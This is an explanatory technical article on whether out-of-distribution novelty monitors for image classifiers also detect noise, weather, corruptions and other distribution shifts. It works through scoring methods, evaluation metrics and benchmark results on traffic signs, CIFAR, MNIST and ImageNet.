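# Do novelty detectors also catch other kinds of out-of-distribution input?

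## What a novelty monitor does and what else can go wrong with an input

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising when an input to a machine-learning model in use differs from the model's training data. It is needed because a classifier returns an answer from a fixed list for any input, often with high confidence. Engineers therefore run a monitor beside it, a program that scores how unusual each input is and triggers some action when the score is too high. Work under the name of OOD detection goes back to 2017, and most of it has aimed to detect inputs from classes the model never learned. In their survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) call this the mainstream of the field. But inputs can also go wrong because of fog, a cracked lens or a hospital's new scanner, and a monitor that engineers chose for its record on unknown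 classes will receive those inputs too.

*Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (Ferreira, Arlat and colleagues, 2021) tests monitors on a small convolutional network that sorts photographs of German road signs into 43 classes. The network's hidden layers reduce each photograph to a list of numbers called features, with 128 in the last hidden layer. A final layer combines these 128 features into 43 logits, one raw score per class, which can take any value. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one, and the class with the largest probability is the network's answer. The monitor computes its own score from the pixels, features, logits or probabilities. If that score is above a threshold, the monitor raises an alarm and cancels the network's answer.

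Setting the threshold requires no examples of strange inputs. Developers usually run the monitor on normal photographs and pick the value that lets a chosen share of them through, commonly 95%.

The simplest response to an alarm is to discard the network's answer. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) describes others: handing control to a human driver, braking, switching to a backup sensor, or filtering the fog out of the image and trying again. Which of these helps depends on what went wrong, so the kind of shift matters to the engineer even after the monitor has caught it. A second camera helps when the first one fails, but not when the network has no class for a sign.

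### Kinds of shift

Let X be the image and Y its correct label. Let P be their distribution in the training data and P′ their distribution on the road. An in-distribution input comes from the same source and the same classes as the training data. An OOD input differs from that data in some way, and these differences fall into rough groups.

A sign belongs to a novel class if none of the 43 labels is right for it, as with a Belgian sign that has no German counterpart. Researchers also call this semantic shift, and Yang and colleagues write it as P(Y) ≠ P′(Y). They add that P(X) changes too, since new kinds of sign are also new kinds of image. But P(Y) can also change without a novel class, for example when a month on motorways changes the mix of the 43 signs the car sees. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of detection methods, uses the stricter condition that the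 true label lies outside the set the model learned.

Under covariate shift, the signs are the same but the images look different, which may be because of snow, dusk or a new camera. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) defines it as a change in P(X) that leaves P(Y|X), the probability of each label given the image, unchanged. For example, a stop sign in fog is still a stop sign. Yang and colleagues use a slightly different condition, that P(Y) stays fixed, and they include changes of style and adversarial examples (inputs an attacker has altered to fool the model).

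In their traffic-sign benchmark, Ferreira and colleagues define noise as deterioration, typically grain or blur, caused by a small sensor failure or interference in the surroundings. The content remains recognisable, so most authors classify noise and other corruptions as covariate shift. Ferreira and colleagues use "anomaly" for damage so severe that the image loses its meaning, as with a black frame. An anomaly also comes from a faulty sensor, but it resembles a novel class because all 43 possible answers are wrong.

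The boundaries between these groups are not sharp. For example, there is no particular density of fog at which an image of a stop sign no longer counts as one. Whether an input is novel also depends on the list of labels. The traffic-sign benchmark gives the example of a dog classifier shown a new type of dog, which is a new class if the labels are breeds but a covariate shift if the label is "dog".

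Two papers can both report a result on "semantic shift" or "anomalies" and have tested different inputs, because papers define these terms differently. The 2024 survey by Ferreira and colleagues uses "semantic shift" for familiar classes with unusual attributes, such as a truck lying on its side, or pedestrians in winter coats when the training images came from summer. Yang and colleagues use it for new classes. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, include both meanings. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) ties "anomaly" to covariate shift, while *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024) divides anomalies into sensory anomalies, which are covariate shifts, and semantic anomalies, which are the same as novelties.

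There is also disagreement about what a monitor should flag. If the classifier correctly identifies a foggy stop sign, the monitor arguably doesn't need to flag it. Zhang and colleagues count such images as in-distribution.

### Five scores

Five ways of computing the score recur in the experiments. Here h stands for the 128 features of the last hidden layer, and z₁ to z₄₃ stand for the logits.

The oldest is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed as a baseline:

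MSP(x) = maxₖ exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The monitor flags inputs with a low maximum softmax probability (MSP). This score requires no extra computation, because the classifier already produces it. However, it discards the overall level of the logits, since adding the same constant to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged. For example, with three classes instead of 43, the logits (12, 2, 2) and (6, −4, −4) both give an MSP of 0.9999, although the network's response to the second input was much weaker.

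The energy score keeps that level. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define it, in its simplest form, as

E(x) = −log Σₖ exp(zₖ)

and flag inputs whose energy is high. The two inputs above have energies of about −12 and −6, so they no longer tie. Liu and colleagues show a real pair of this kind from a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes of animals and vehicles. One CIFAR-10 image and one photograph of a house number had maximum probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11. The link between the scores is exact: log MSP(x) = E(x) + maxₖ zₖ. For normal inputs the energy tends to be low and the largest logit high, so in the sum the two partly cancel, and MSP loses some of the contrast.

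Energy discards disagreement among the classes. An ambiguous input with logits (5, 5, −5) has an energy of −5.7, while a clear one with logits (5, −5, −5) has an energy of −5.0. Energy therefore ranks the ambiguous input as more normal, whereas MSP would give it only 0.5 and rank it as far stranger. *TriScore* (2026) points to another weakness. Some classes get systematically larger logits than others on normal data, whatever the particular image shows, and the raw energy mixes this class bias into the score. To correct for this, *TriScore* first subtracts the average logits of the training distribution.

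ODIN, from Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, starts from MSP and changes two things. It divides every logit by a temperature T before applying the softmax, which gives a score S(x; T). When T is large, say 1,000, the exponentials become nearly straight lines and the ranking depends almost entirely on the average gap between the largest logit and the rest. Then it nudges the image in the direction that raises the score,

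x̃ = x − ε · sign(−∇ₓ log S(x; T))

and scores the nudged image x̃ in place of the original. Here ∇ₓ is the gradient with respect to the pixels and ε is a small step. To a first approximation the logarithm of the score rises by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient. Liang and colleagues found that this gradient tends to be larger for normal images, so the nudge lifts them more and the two groups move apart.

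ODIN's score thus depends on the logits and on how sharply they respond to changes in the pixels. Like MSP, it ignores any constant added to all the logits, so (12, 2, 2) and (6, −4, −4) stay tied when the temperature is raised, and only the gradient could separate them. Liang and colleagues chose ODIN's two settings, the temperature and ε, using 1,000 held-out images from each OOD dataset. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) observes that this gives a separate ε for every OOD dataset in the test, which isn't possible for an engineer who doesn't know what kinds of input will arrive.

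The Mahalanobis score leaves the logits aside and works with the features. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the mean feature vector μₖ of each class over the training images, and a single covariance matrix C that describes how features scatter around their class means. A new input's score is its squared distance from the nearest class mean, in units of that scatter:

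D²(x) = minₖ (h − μₖ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (h − μₖ)

The matrix C⁻¹ weights deviations according to how much the features normally vary. If the features are uncorrelated, a deviation of 2 adds 16 to the distance when the feature's standard deviation is 0.5, but only 1 when it is 2. The score doesn't use the final layer, so it misses any sign there that the classifier was undecided. It also discards the direction of the deviation and keeps only its scaled length.

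"Mahalanobis" in a results table can mean any of several detectors, some much stronger than others. Lee and colleagues add a small ODIN-style change to the input and combine distances from many layers, using weights fitted on validation images. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, set the threshold to accept 95% of normal images, and counted how many images of house numbers each detector rejected. The plain Mahalanobis distance caught 54.5%, the full version 96.4%, MSP 32.5% and ODIN 86.6%. A later variant, Mahalanobis++, rescales every feature vector to length one before measuring, which brings the features closer to the bell-shaped distribution that the method assumes. *MahaVar* (2026) builds on it. The drawback of rescaling is that the score no longer depends on the length of the feature vector, as *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training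 Paradigm Shifts* (2025) notes. If low contrast merely shrank all the features in proportion, Mahalanobis++ would give the same score as before.

The last of the five, ViM (virtual-logit matching), joins features and logits. *ViM* (2022) proceeds as follows.

1. Shift the origin of the feature space so that the final layer needs no constant term, and find the few directions along which the training features extend most. These span the principal subspace.
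2. For a new input, measure r, the length of the part of its feature vector that lies outside this subspace.
3. Multiply r by a constant α. *In or Out?* (2023) writes the constant out: the sum of the largest logits over the training images, divided by the sum of their values of r. This puts αr on the same scale as a real logit.
4. Add αr to the list as an extra "virtual" logit and apply the softmax. The probability of the virtual class is the score.

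The ViM score is exp(αr) / (exp(αr) + Σₖ exp(zₖ)). It ranks inputs in the same order as αr + E(x), so ViM is the energy score plus a term for features that point in unfamiliar directions. It discards which unfamiliar direction the features point in, along with any movement inside the principal subspace that doesn't change the logits.

The traffic-sign network's final layer maps 128 features to 43 logits, so the features can move in at least 85 independent directions without changing any logit. MSP and energy cannot detect such a move. Mahalanobis distance can, and so can ViM if the move leaves the principal subspace. No score computed only from the last hidden layer can recover information that earlier layers removed, which may be part of why Lee and colleagues often got better separation from earlier layers.

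Dario and colleagues take a stricter view because all these scores depend on the network, not just the image. An alarm may mean that the input was odd or that the network misread an ordinary one, and the score doesn't show which. They would therefore reserve the name "OOD monitor" for programs that use only the input and its accompanying data.

### Measuring a detector

A detector with a fixed threshold has two error rates. The false alarm rate is the share of normal inputs it flags, and the miss rate is the share of shifted inputs it lets pass. Moving the threshold to lower one rate raises the other.

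AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, lets us compare detectors without choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a detector rates a random shifted input as stranger than a random normal one. A perfect detector gets 100%, and random guessing gets 50%. Below 50%, the detector usually rates shifted inputs as more normal than the normal ones.

AUROC depends only on how a score ranks inputs, so a score can be badly wrong as a measure of confidence and still separate one kind of input from another. Hendrycks and Gimpel gave random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and its average confidence was 91%. The AUROC for separating noise from digits was still 90%, because confidence on real digits was usually even higher.

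Many papers also report "FPR at 95% TPR", the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%, but its meaning depends on which inputs count as positives. Liang and colleagues treat normal inputs as the positives, so their figure is the miss rate when the false alarm rate is 5%. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD inputs as the positives, so their figure is the false alarm rate when the miss rate is 5%.

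A lower miss rate at a fixed false-alarm rate does not guarantee a higher AUROC. When Liu and colleagues replaced MSP with the energy score on a CIFAR-10 network, the miss rate on house numbers at 5% false alarms fell from 48.5% to 35.6%, but AUROC also fell, from 91.9% to 91.0%.

None of these measures accounts for how rare strange inputs are. Suppose one sign in a thousand belongs to a new class, and a monitor catches 98% of those at a 5% false alarm rate. Out of 100,000 signs, it will flag 98 of the 100 new ones and 4,995 ordinary ones, so about one alarm in 52 is genuine.

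### A monitor that reads one of two features

A toy example shows why a monitor that catches one kind of shift may not catch another. Suppose an image has just two features, u, which describes the shape on the sign, and v, which describes the colour cast of the photograph. On normal data, the two are independent and each follows the standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The monitor flags an image when |u| exceeds 1.96. This is the Mahalanobis detector for a single class and a single feature, with a threshold of 1.96² ≈ 3.84, and it falsely flags 5% of normal images.

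| Input | What changes | Share flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | nothing | 5% | – |
| Novel class | u moves by 4 | 98% | 99.5% |
| New camera | v moves by 4 | 5% | 50% |
| Haze | the spread of u halves | 0.01% | 29.5% |

The new sign moves u to around 4, and only about one such image in fifty falls below the threshold. The new camera moves v just as far relative to normal variation, but the monitor flags these images exactly as often as normal ones because its score doesn't depend on v. A monitor that also used v would catch them, but it would miss slightly more images of the new sign if the false alarm rate had to stay at 5%.

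Haze washes out the shapes, so u still averages 0 but with a standard deviation of 0.5. A hazy image now has to lie 3.92 standard deviations out to trigger the alarm, and about one in eleven thousand does. The AUROC, which is the probability that a hazy image has a larger |u| than a normal one, is 1 − (2/π) arctan 2, or 29.5%. Reading more of the network would not fix this, since the score already contains the feature that changed. Haze moves that feature towards the centre, and every distance score rates inputs at the centre as the safest. Reversing the rule would hardly help either. A monitor that flagged the 5% of normal images with the smallest |u| would catch only 10% of the hazy ones and would miss the new sign almost completely.

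In the toy case the new class changes only u, but tests on real images usually change more than the class. The standard test trains a network on one dataset and takes the OOD images from another, so the camera, cropping and style change too. Liang and colleagues ran one experiment that separates these changes. They trained a network on 80 of the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, a dataset similar to CIFAR-10, and held back the other 20 as novel classes from the same source. At a 5% false alarm rate, ODIN missed 22.7% of cropped images from a different dataset, while MSP missed 72.9%. On the 20 held-back classes, ODIN missed 81.1% and MSP 84.1%. Most of ODIN's advantage disappeared when the new classes came from the same source as the old ones, so much of the novelty detection measured by the standard test may be detection of a change in appearance.

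That could mean that a novelty detector will also catch fog and faulty cameras, or only that it picks up the particular changes in appearance that happen to separate two popular datasets. The toy case allows either outcome, and in a trained network nobody knows in advance which features a given shift will move, or in which direction. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether a detector's results on novel classes predict its results on other kinds of shift.

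## Three monitors tested on 79 datasets of faulty images

The traffic-sign study by Ferreira, Arlat and colleagues, the source of the example network above, was the first benchmark to test novelty monitors on this whole range of inputs. They built 79 test datasets in five categories: novel classes, noise, anomalies, distributional shifts (their name for covariate shifts such as snow and fog) and adversarial attacks. They concluded that the three monitors they tried were no more accurate than one that raises alarms at random. This conclusion fits their results on novel classes fairly well but poorly matches those on weather.

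The classifier was LeNet, a small convolutional network from the 1990s. The team trained one copy on CIFAR-10 and another on the German traffic signs. They chose every monitor's settings using only normal images, which makes this a stricter test than those in many of the papers that introduce detectors.

### How the three monitors work

Sabokrou, Khalooei and colleagues (2018) proposed ALOOC, a monitor that reconstructs an image and checks the copy, in *Adversarially Learned One-Class Classifier for Novelty Detection*. They train two networks against each other on normal images alone. The reconstructor R receives an image with random noise added and has to return the clean original, while the discriminator D learns to distinguish real images from R's copies. R's training objective rewards copies that D classifies as real and penalises the squared difference between copy and original, ‖X −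 R(X)‖². After training, R cleans up familiar images and distorts unfamiliar ones. The monitor then runs D on the copy and flags the image if D gives it a low score.

Ferreira, Arlat and colleagues used the squared difference as the score instead of D's output, which could greatly affect whether the monitor detects noise. Suppose the camera adds grain with standard deviation σ and R removes all of it. D then receives a clean picture and gives it a normal score, so the original monitor misses the grain by design. The squared difference still contains the grain that R removed, about σ² per pixel, so a monitor that uses it may well raise an alarm.

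The box monitor comes from Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*. It works in three steps.

1. Run the training images of each class through the network, and keep the feature vectors of those it classifies correctly.
2. Group these vectors into clusters. For each cluster, record the smallest and largest value of every feature. These intervals are the sides of a box.
3. For a new image, take the class that the network predicts and check whether the image's features lie inside one of that class's boxes. If they don't, raise an alarm.

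Henzinger and colleagues give a small example with two classes and a layer with two features. The box for the first class runs from 0 to 0.04 in the first feature and from 0.27 to 0.39 in the second. The box for the second class runs from 0.30 to 0.52 in the first feature and from 0.45 to 0.51 in the second. A new image with features (0.35, 0.47) passes if the network predicts the second class and triggers an alarm if it predicts the first.

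The box monitor never rejects an image it was built from. False alarms come from normal images that are slightly more extreme than anything in the training set, and they become common when the box covers many features. If a class has n training images, the chance that a new normal image falls outside their range on any one feature is 2/(n + 1). With 500 training images, about 0.8% of normal images would fall outside the range on at least one of two independent features, and about 40% would on at least one of 128. Real features are correlated, which lowers the 40% figure. Henzinger and colleagues suggest enlarging the boxes if false alarms are a problem.

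Henzinger and colleagues box every neuron in the layer, whereas the 2021 benchmark used two-dimensional boxes. Two-dimensional boxes reduce each image to two numbers before the check, so the monitor misses any shift that leaves those numbers unchanged, like the new camera in the toy example. Convolutional layers are also difficult to box because each value belongs to a particular place in the image, so a sign a few pixels further left can fall outside the box. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) presents a later version of the monitor that deals with this by summarising each channel over all positions. It builds the boxes from the channel's minimum, its maximum and the fraction of positions where it is active.

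The third monitor is ODIN, which in this benchmark had to do without the tuning on OOD images that its inventors gave it.

### The Matthews correlation

A box monitor gives only a yes or a no, so it has no score to rank images by and no AUROC. The benchmark therefore relies on the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is the ordinary correlation between two yes/no variables: whether the image is shifted, and whether the monitor flags it. Let TP be the number of shifted images flagged, FN the number of shifted images missed, FP the number of normal images flagged and TN the number of normal images accepted. Then

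MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

A perfect monitor gets 1 and a random one gets about 0. A monitor that is wrong every time gets −1.

The formula is easier to read in terms of rates. Let d be the share of shifted images flagged, f the false alarm rate, π the share of test images that are shifted, and q the share of all images flagged. The same quantity is then

MCC = (d − f) · √(π(1 − π) / (q(1 − q)))

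The sign of the MCC depends only on d − f, so a negative value means the monitor flags shifted images less often than normal ones. For example, in a test with equal numbers of normal and shifted images and a false alarm rate of 5%, a monitor that catches 20% of the shifted images gets an MCC of 0.23.

### What the benchmark found

On novel classes, the task they were designed for, the monitors' correlations ranged from roughly 0.01 to 0.23. A random monitor tested on 10,000 images would score within 0.02 of zero about 95% of the time, so a monitor at the bottom of that range is hard to distinguish from a random one. A monitor at the top is poor but better than chance.

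Weather gave much more extreme results. On traffic signs, the reconstruction monitor scored 0.81 in heavy snow and −0.28 in heavy fog. A random monitor would get neither score. If each test held equal numbers of normal and shifted signs, a monitor that flagged 17% of the normal ones would score 0.81 by flagging 97% of the snowy ones, and −0.28 by flagging only 1% of the foggy ones. An engineer who tested this monitor only on snow would think it excellent, but it would be more likely to cancel the network's answer for a normal sign than for a foggy one.

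The likely reason is the same one that made the toy monitor fail in haze. Snow adds bright specks that R never learned to reproduce, so they remain in the difference between image and copy. Fog removes detail and contrast. If it cuts the contrast to 40% and the copy fades in proportion, the squared difference falls to 16% of its usual value, and the monitor rates the foggy sign as more normal than a clear one. Ferreira, Arlat and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it would account for the direction of both results.

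The paper's tables give no comparable figures for noise or anomalies, and Ecosyste.ms' *PRDC_2021_SUT_module*, a catalogue entry for the code that ran the experiments, lists the code's dependencies but no results. The missing results are important because the choice between the two reconstruction scores should matter most for grain, and an all-black frame might be very easy to reconstruct.

The benchmark also measured how monitors affect performance on normal data. The network alone scored 0.96, on a scale where 1 is perfect. With a monitor cancelling some of its answers, the system scored between 0.50 and 0.64. For a car that mostly sees ordinary signs, this is arguably a more serious problem than the weak detection. The comparison with a random monitor hides this problem, because a random monitor that raised few alarms would have lowered the score much less.

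### Trouble in the error rates

The tables also report miss rates and false alarm rates, but these are hard to trust. A monitor with a fixed threshold flags the same normal images whatever they are mixed with, so its false alarm rate should stay constant across shifts while its miss rate varies. In the published figures for ODIN on CIFAR-10, the false alarm rate varies while the miss rate stays at 0.81.

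The two columns may be swapped, perhaps because papers differ on which images count as positives. ODIN would then be flagging 81% of normal images, which would make it useless as a monitor. If the columns are right, ODIN missed 81% of the shifted images in every test, and it would be strange for that figure to be the same each time.

The Matthews correlation (MCC) avoids this problem. Exchanging the labels "normal" and "shifted" for both the images and the monitor's answers swaps TP with TN and FP with FN, which leaves the MCC unchanged. ODIN's MCC therefore has an upper limit whichever column is which, because in an equal mix of normal and shifted images, a monitor with either error rate at 0.81 cannot have an MCC above 0.32. Some rows of the tables still look odd by this measure, so the broad pattern is more reliable than any single value.

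### Whether a better monitor would have done better

The study shows that results on one kind of weather may not carry over to another, and that a weak monitor can look strong when tested on only one kind of shift. It can't show that a good novelty detector fails on other inputs, because these monitors were already weak on novel classes.

The set-up was also crude. LeNet is a small network, and a monitor that uses the network's features depends on how well the network has learned to separate its classes. The thresholds may have been poor too. Dang et al. (2024) note in *Can We Defend Against the Unknown?* that few studies examine how to choose a threshold, and that those studies usually assume the inputs in use will resemble the training data.

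A later test of the box monitor suggests that the set-up accounts for much of the weakness. Two years after the benchmark, Ferreira, Guerin and colleagues tested it in *SENA*, mostly on ResNets, a much deeper type of network. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data and traffic signs as the novel classes, its correlation was 0.66, compared with 0.11 in 2021. Across 16 pairs of datasets with novel classes, its correlation ranged from 0.41 to 0.93. Some of the gain comes from a change in scoring, because *SENA* counts an alarm as correct whenever the network's answer is wrong, even on a normal image. The network is always wrong on novel classes, so in these tests the two scoring methods differ only in how they treat normal images. On 16 covariate shifts, such as blur and raised contrast, the monitor's correlation ranged from 0.32 to 0.72.

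*Monitizer* (Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to the missing case of a good novelty detector tested on other inputs. It presents a tool that runs 19 monitors on separate categories of OOD input. One test used a small fully connected network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The novel classes came from KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters, and the other inputs were altered digits. The table gives the AUROC, in per cent, for four of the monitors. GradNorm, which the previous scores don't include, measures the size of the gradients inside the network and treats large ones as a sign of familiar input.

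| Input | Mahalanobis | GradNorm | Energy | ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novel classes (KMNIST) | 97 | 84 | 82 | 54 |
| Gaussian noise | 66 | 89 | 65 | 50 |
| Rotation | 67 | 79 | 61 | 50 |
| Raised contrast | 49 | 20 | 41 | 50 |
| Inverted colours | 100 | 0 | 21 | 43 |

Mahalanobis distance is nearly perfect on the Japanese characters but no better than chance on raised contrast. GradNorm does best of all 19 monitors on noise, yet it ranks every inverted digit as more normal than the ordinary ones. This is probably because MNIST digits are white on black, so inverting them makes most of the image bright and produces larger responses throughout the network. Energy also gives more normal scores to inputs that produce large responses, and it too tends to rank inverted digits as more normal than ordinary ones. ODIN, with its settings untuned, stays close to chance in every row, much as it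 did on novel classes in the 2021 benchmark.

In this comparison, the figures for energy and for the largest logit add up to exactly 100 in all five rows. Since energy is roughly the largest logit with its sign reversed, the tool probably scored one of the two backwards. Energy's 82% on the Japanese characters suggests that the error is in the largest-logit column. The Mahalanobis result isn't affected, because reversing its sign wouldn't turn 97% on novel classes and 49% on contrast into good scores on both. But that result comes from a very simple network on very simple images, so the tests on larger networks, beginning with the BROAD benchmark, carry more weight.

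## A distance-based detector on unrelated images, new classes and failing cameras

Mahalanobis distance performs just as unevenly on a larger network. Techapanurak and Okatani (2021), in *Practical Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods for Image Classification*, tested it on ResNet-50, a 50-layer network for photographs. It ranked near the top at recognising photographs unrelated to the classifier's subject, but near the bottom at recognising unseen classes of the same subject and at helping to predict how many mistakes the classifier makes as picture quality declines.

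Techapanurak and Okatani trained some of the networks on the new task from random weights and fine-tuned others that had already been trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They used no OOD images to tune the detectors, and they chose ODIN's step size using normal images, as in *Generalized ODIN*. The Mahalanobis detector added up the distances to the predicted class at several layers, with equal weights. A version that learned the weights from adversarial examples usually did worse.

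The study also includes two detectors that were not in the experiments above. MC dropout switches off about half of the last layer's inputs at random, repeats this ten times and averages the maximum probabilities. The cosine detector compares the direction of the feature vector with a learned direction for each class.

### Unrelated images and new classes

For the unrelated images, Techapanurak and Okatani used five datasets: dogs, plant seedlings, food, birds and cars. They trained a classifier on each dataset and tested it on the other four, which gives 20 pairs. For the new classes, they trained on 20 dog breeds and held back five, then trained on 46 dishes and held back 47. The table gives the AUROC in per cent for fine-tuned networks, with the scores for unrelated images averaged over all 20 pairs.

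| Detector | Unrelated images | New dog breeds | New foods |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 94.5 | 88.7 | 84.6 |
| MC dropout | 95.3 | 89.8 | 84.7 |
| ODIN | 93.8 | 85.3 | 74.7 |
| Cosine | 98.4 | 94.1 | 85.7 |
| Mahalanobis | 98.5 | 78.7 | 61.9 |

Unrelated images are easy for all of these detectors, and about half of Mahalanobis distance's lead over MSP comes from one pair, the food classifier given plant seedlings, where MSP scored 54.3% and Mahalanobis 97.5%. Mahalanobis was less dependable on networks trained from scratch. It still beat MSP on average, by 81.6% to 68.9%, but it scored only 63.9% at separating cars from food, compared with 93.5% for MSP.

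On new classes, the distance-based detector did worse than MSP in every test. Without pre-training, it was close to chance on both dogs and food. In two further tests with fine-tuned networks, it scored 62.2% against MSP's 72.1% on cat breeds, and 64.2% against 84.2% when the known and new foods were swapped.

The dog result needs some caution because ImageNet contains 118 dog breeds, including some of those held out. Techapanurak and Okatani left this overlap in deliberately because it could also occur in practice. For food, they removed the eight dishes that ImageNet contains, and Mahalanobis fell even further behind than on dogs.

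### Predicting the error rate of a batch

An ageing outdoor camera poses a different problem. Its pictures still show known classes, and a slight blur may do no harm. The operator wants to know whether the classifier is still accurate enough, and can use many pictures to find out. Elsahar and Gallé (2019), in *To Annotate or Not?*, had studied how to predict such a drop in performance for language models. Techapanurak and Okatani adapted the idea to images:

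1. Corrupt some labelled images in several ways. For each corrupted set, record the average detection score S̄ and the classifier's error rate.
2. Fit a small network f that predicts the error rate from S̄.
3. In use, average the scores of the latest unlabelled batch and compute f(S̄). Raise an alarm if the predicted error rate is above a chosen limit.

The experiment used 19 types of corruption at five levels of severity. Six types were used to fit f and the other 13 to test it, over 20 random splits. The next table shows how far the predicted error rate was from the true one, in percentage points, so lower is better. Proxy-A distance (PAD), a measure from the language work, is computed by training a second classifier to tell the new batch from normal data. The more easily that classifier succeeds, the larger the distance.

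| Detector | ImageNet | Food, fine-tuned | Food, from scratch | Office-31, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 4.6 | 6.4 | 15.8 | 10.6 |
| MC dropout | 4.0 | 5.8 | 15.3 | 9.3 |
| ODIN | 9.1 | 8.9 | 14.7 | 13.4 |
| Cosine | 3.8 | 6.1 | 6.6 | 8.5 |
| Mahalanobis | 15.1 | 15.6 | 15.3 | 7.9 |
| PAD | 11.0 | 17.5 | 16.3 | 16.8 |

On corrupted ImageNet images, the Mahalanobis prediction was off by 15.1 points and the MSP prediction by 4.6. Mahalanobis distance may still have risen on the corrupted images. Suppose blur and grain both raise the average distance by 10, but blur adds 20 points to the error rate and grain adds 50. The function f must predict the same increase for both, so its best compromise is 35, which is 15 points off each time. A monitor that only had to flag corrupted images might still catch all of them.

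Techapanurak and Okatani's explanation is essentially that the Mahalanobis detector measures distance from the training data, so it can treat an image as an anomaly even when the network classifies it correctly. MSP is more closely related to accuracy. If the network is right on 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence, and likewise at every other level, its average confidence equals its accuracy. Corruption usually breaks this equality, but f can correct for that if different corruptions affect it in similar ways. They evidently did not for the food classifier trained from scratch, where MSP was no better than Mahalanobis.

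PAD, which also measures distance, did badly too. In *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021) independently found that common distances between distributions gave unreliable estimates of accuracy, whereas the change in average confidence worked across a variety of shifts and networks.

Confidence-based estimates can also fail. *Estimating Generalization under Distribution Shifts via Domain-Invariant Representations* (2020) used the drop in average confidence directly as the estimate, with no fitted f. When a classifier moved between collections of digits, this estimate was wrong by 41 points on average, mostly because it was too optimistic. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) reports an error of 17.8 points for plain confidence on heart scans with synthetic shifts, which fell to 3.6 with a separate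 confidence threshold for each class. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) argues that any estimate based only on the monitored model becomes unreliable under shift, because the model's predictions are biased.

Distance may still help as a second check. *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift* (2023) counts an image as correctly classified only if the network is confident and the image's features lie close to those of training images. The distance check would catch confident mistakes on images far from the training data.

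### The Office-31 exception

Office-31 contains pictures of the same 31 kinds of object from Amazon product pages, a digital SLR camera and a webcam. Techapanurak and Okatani trained the classifier on the Amazon pictures, fitted f on corrupted versions of them, and predicted the classifier's error rate on batches of 50 camera pictures. With fine-tuned networks, Mahalanobis had the lowest prediction error, at 7.9 points.

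They consider this a coincidence. In their plots, corrupted sets with similar Mahalanobis scores had widely different error rates, so a good prediction on one new source is little evidence of a good prediction on the next. The small size of the test supports their view. It had only two new sources, and the classifier's error rates on them were about 23% and 26%, so f had to be accurate only around one error rate. Mahalanobis's lead over the cosine detector was also small, at 0.6 points with a standard deviation of about 2 for each, and it disappeared when all the pictures from each camera formed a single batch. With networks trained from scratch, Mahalanobis was off by 18.8 points and the cosine detector by 5.6.

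### The cosine detector

The cosine detector did well on all three tasks. It comes from Techapanurak, Suganuma and Okatani (2019), in *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity*. They replace the classifier's last layer with one that computes, for each class k,

cos θₖ = (wₖ · h) / (‖wₖ‖ ‖h‖)

where h is the feature vector and wₖ is a learned direction for the class. The network multiplies these cosines by a scale s, which it predicts from h, and applies the softmax. The detection score is the largest cosine, without s.

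The scale s is necessary because a cosine can't exceed 1. With 1,000 classes, a perfect match (a cosine of 1 for one class and 0 for the rest) would otherwise get a probability of only 0.27%. The scale may also be why the score works. The network can raise its confidence by increasing s, so the cosine can reflect how well the features match the class rather than confidence.

This detector requires retraining the network, which can lower classification accuracy: on ImageNet, it fell from 74.6% to 72.4%. Techapanurak and colleagues suggest keeping the standard network for classification and using the cosine network only for detection, which means running two networks.

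The 2021 comparison has two weaknesses here. Techapanurak and Okatani invented the cosine detector they were testing, and it used a different network from the others. When trained from scratch on dog breeds, that network also classified more accurately (64.2% against 51.9%), which could explain some of the detector's advantage. After fine-tuning, the accuracies were almost equal, and the cosine detector still led MSP by more than five points on new breeds.

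### Why nearby classes are difficult

Techapanurak and Okatani blame the Mahalanobis result on new classes on the single covariance matrix, which gives every class the same shape. Suppose there is one feature and two equally common classes whose means are far apart, one tight (standard deviation 0.5) and one loose (1.5). The shared variance is 1.25. A threshold with 5% false alarms then lies about 2.47 from each mean, and practically all the false alarms come from the loose class. A new class 2 away from the tight class's mean is four of that class's standard deviations out, but the detector doesn't flag it. The detector still flags an unrelated image 10 away from both means, so sharing the covariance matrix does no harm there.

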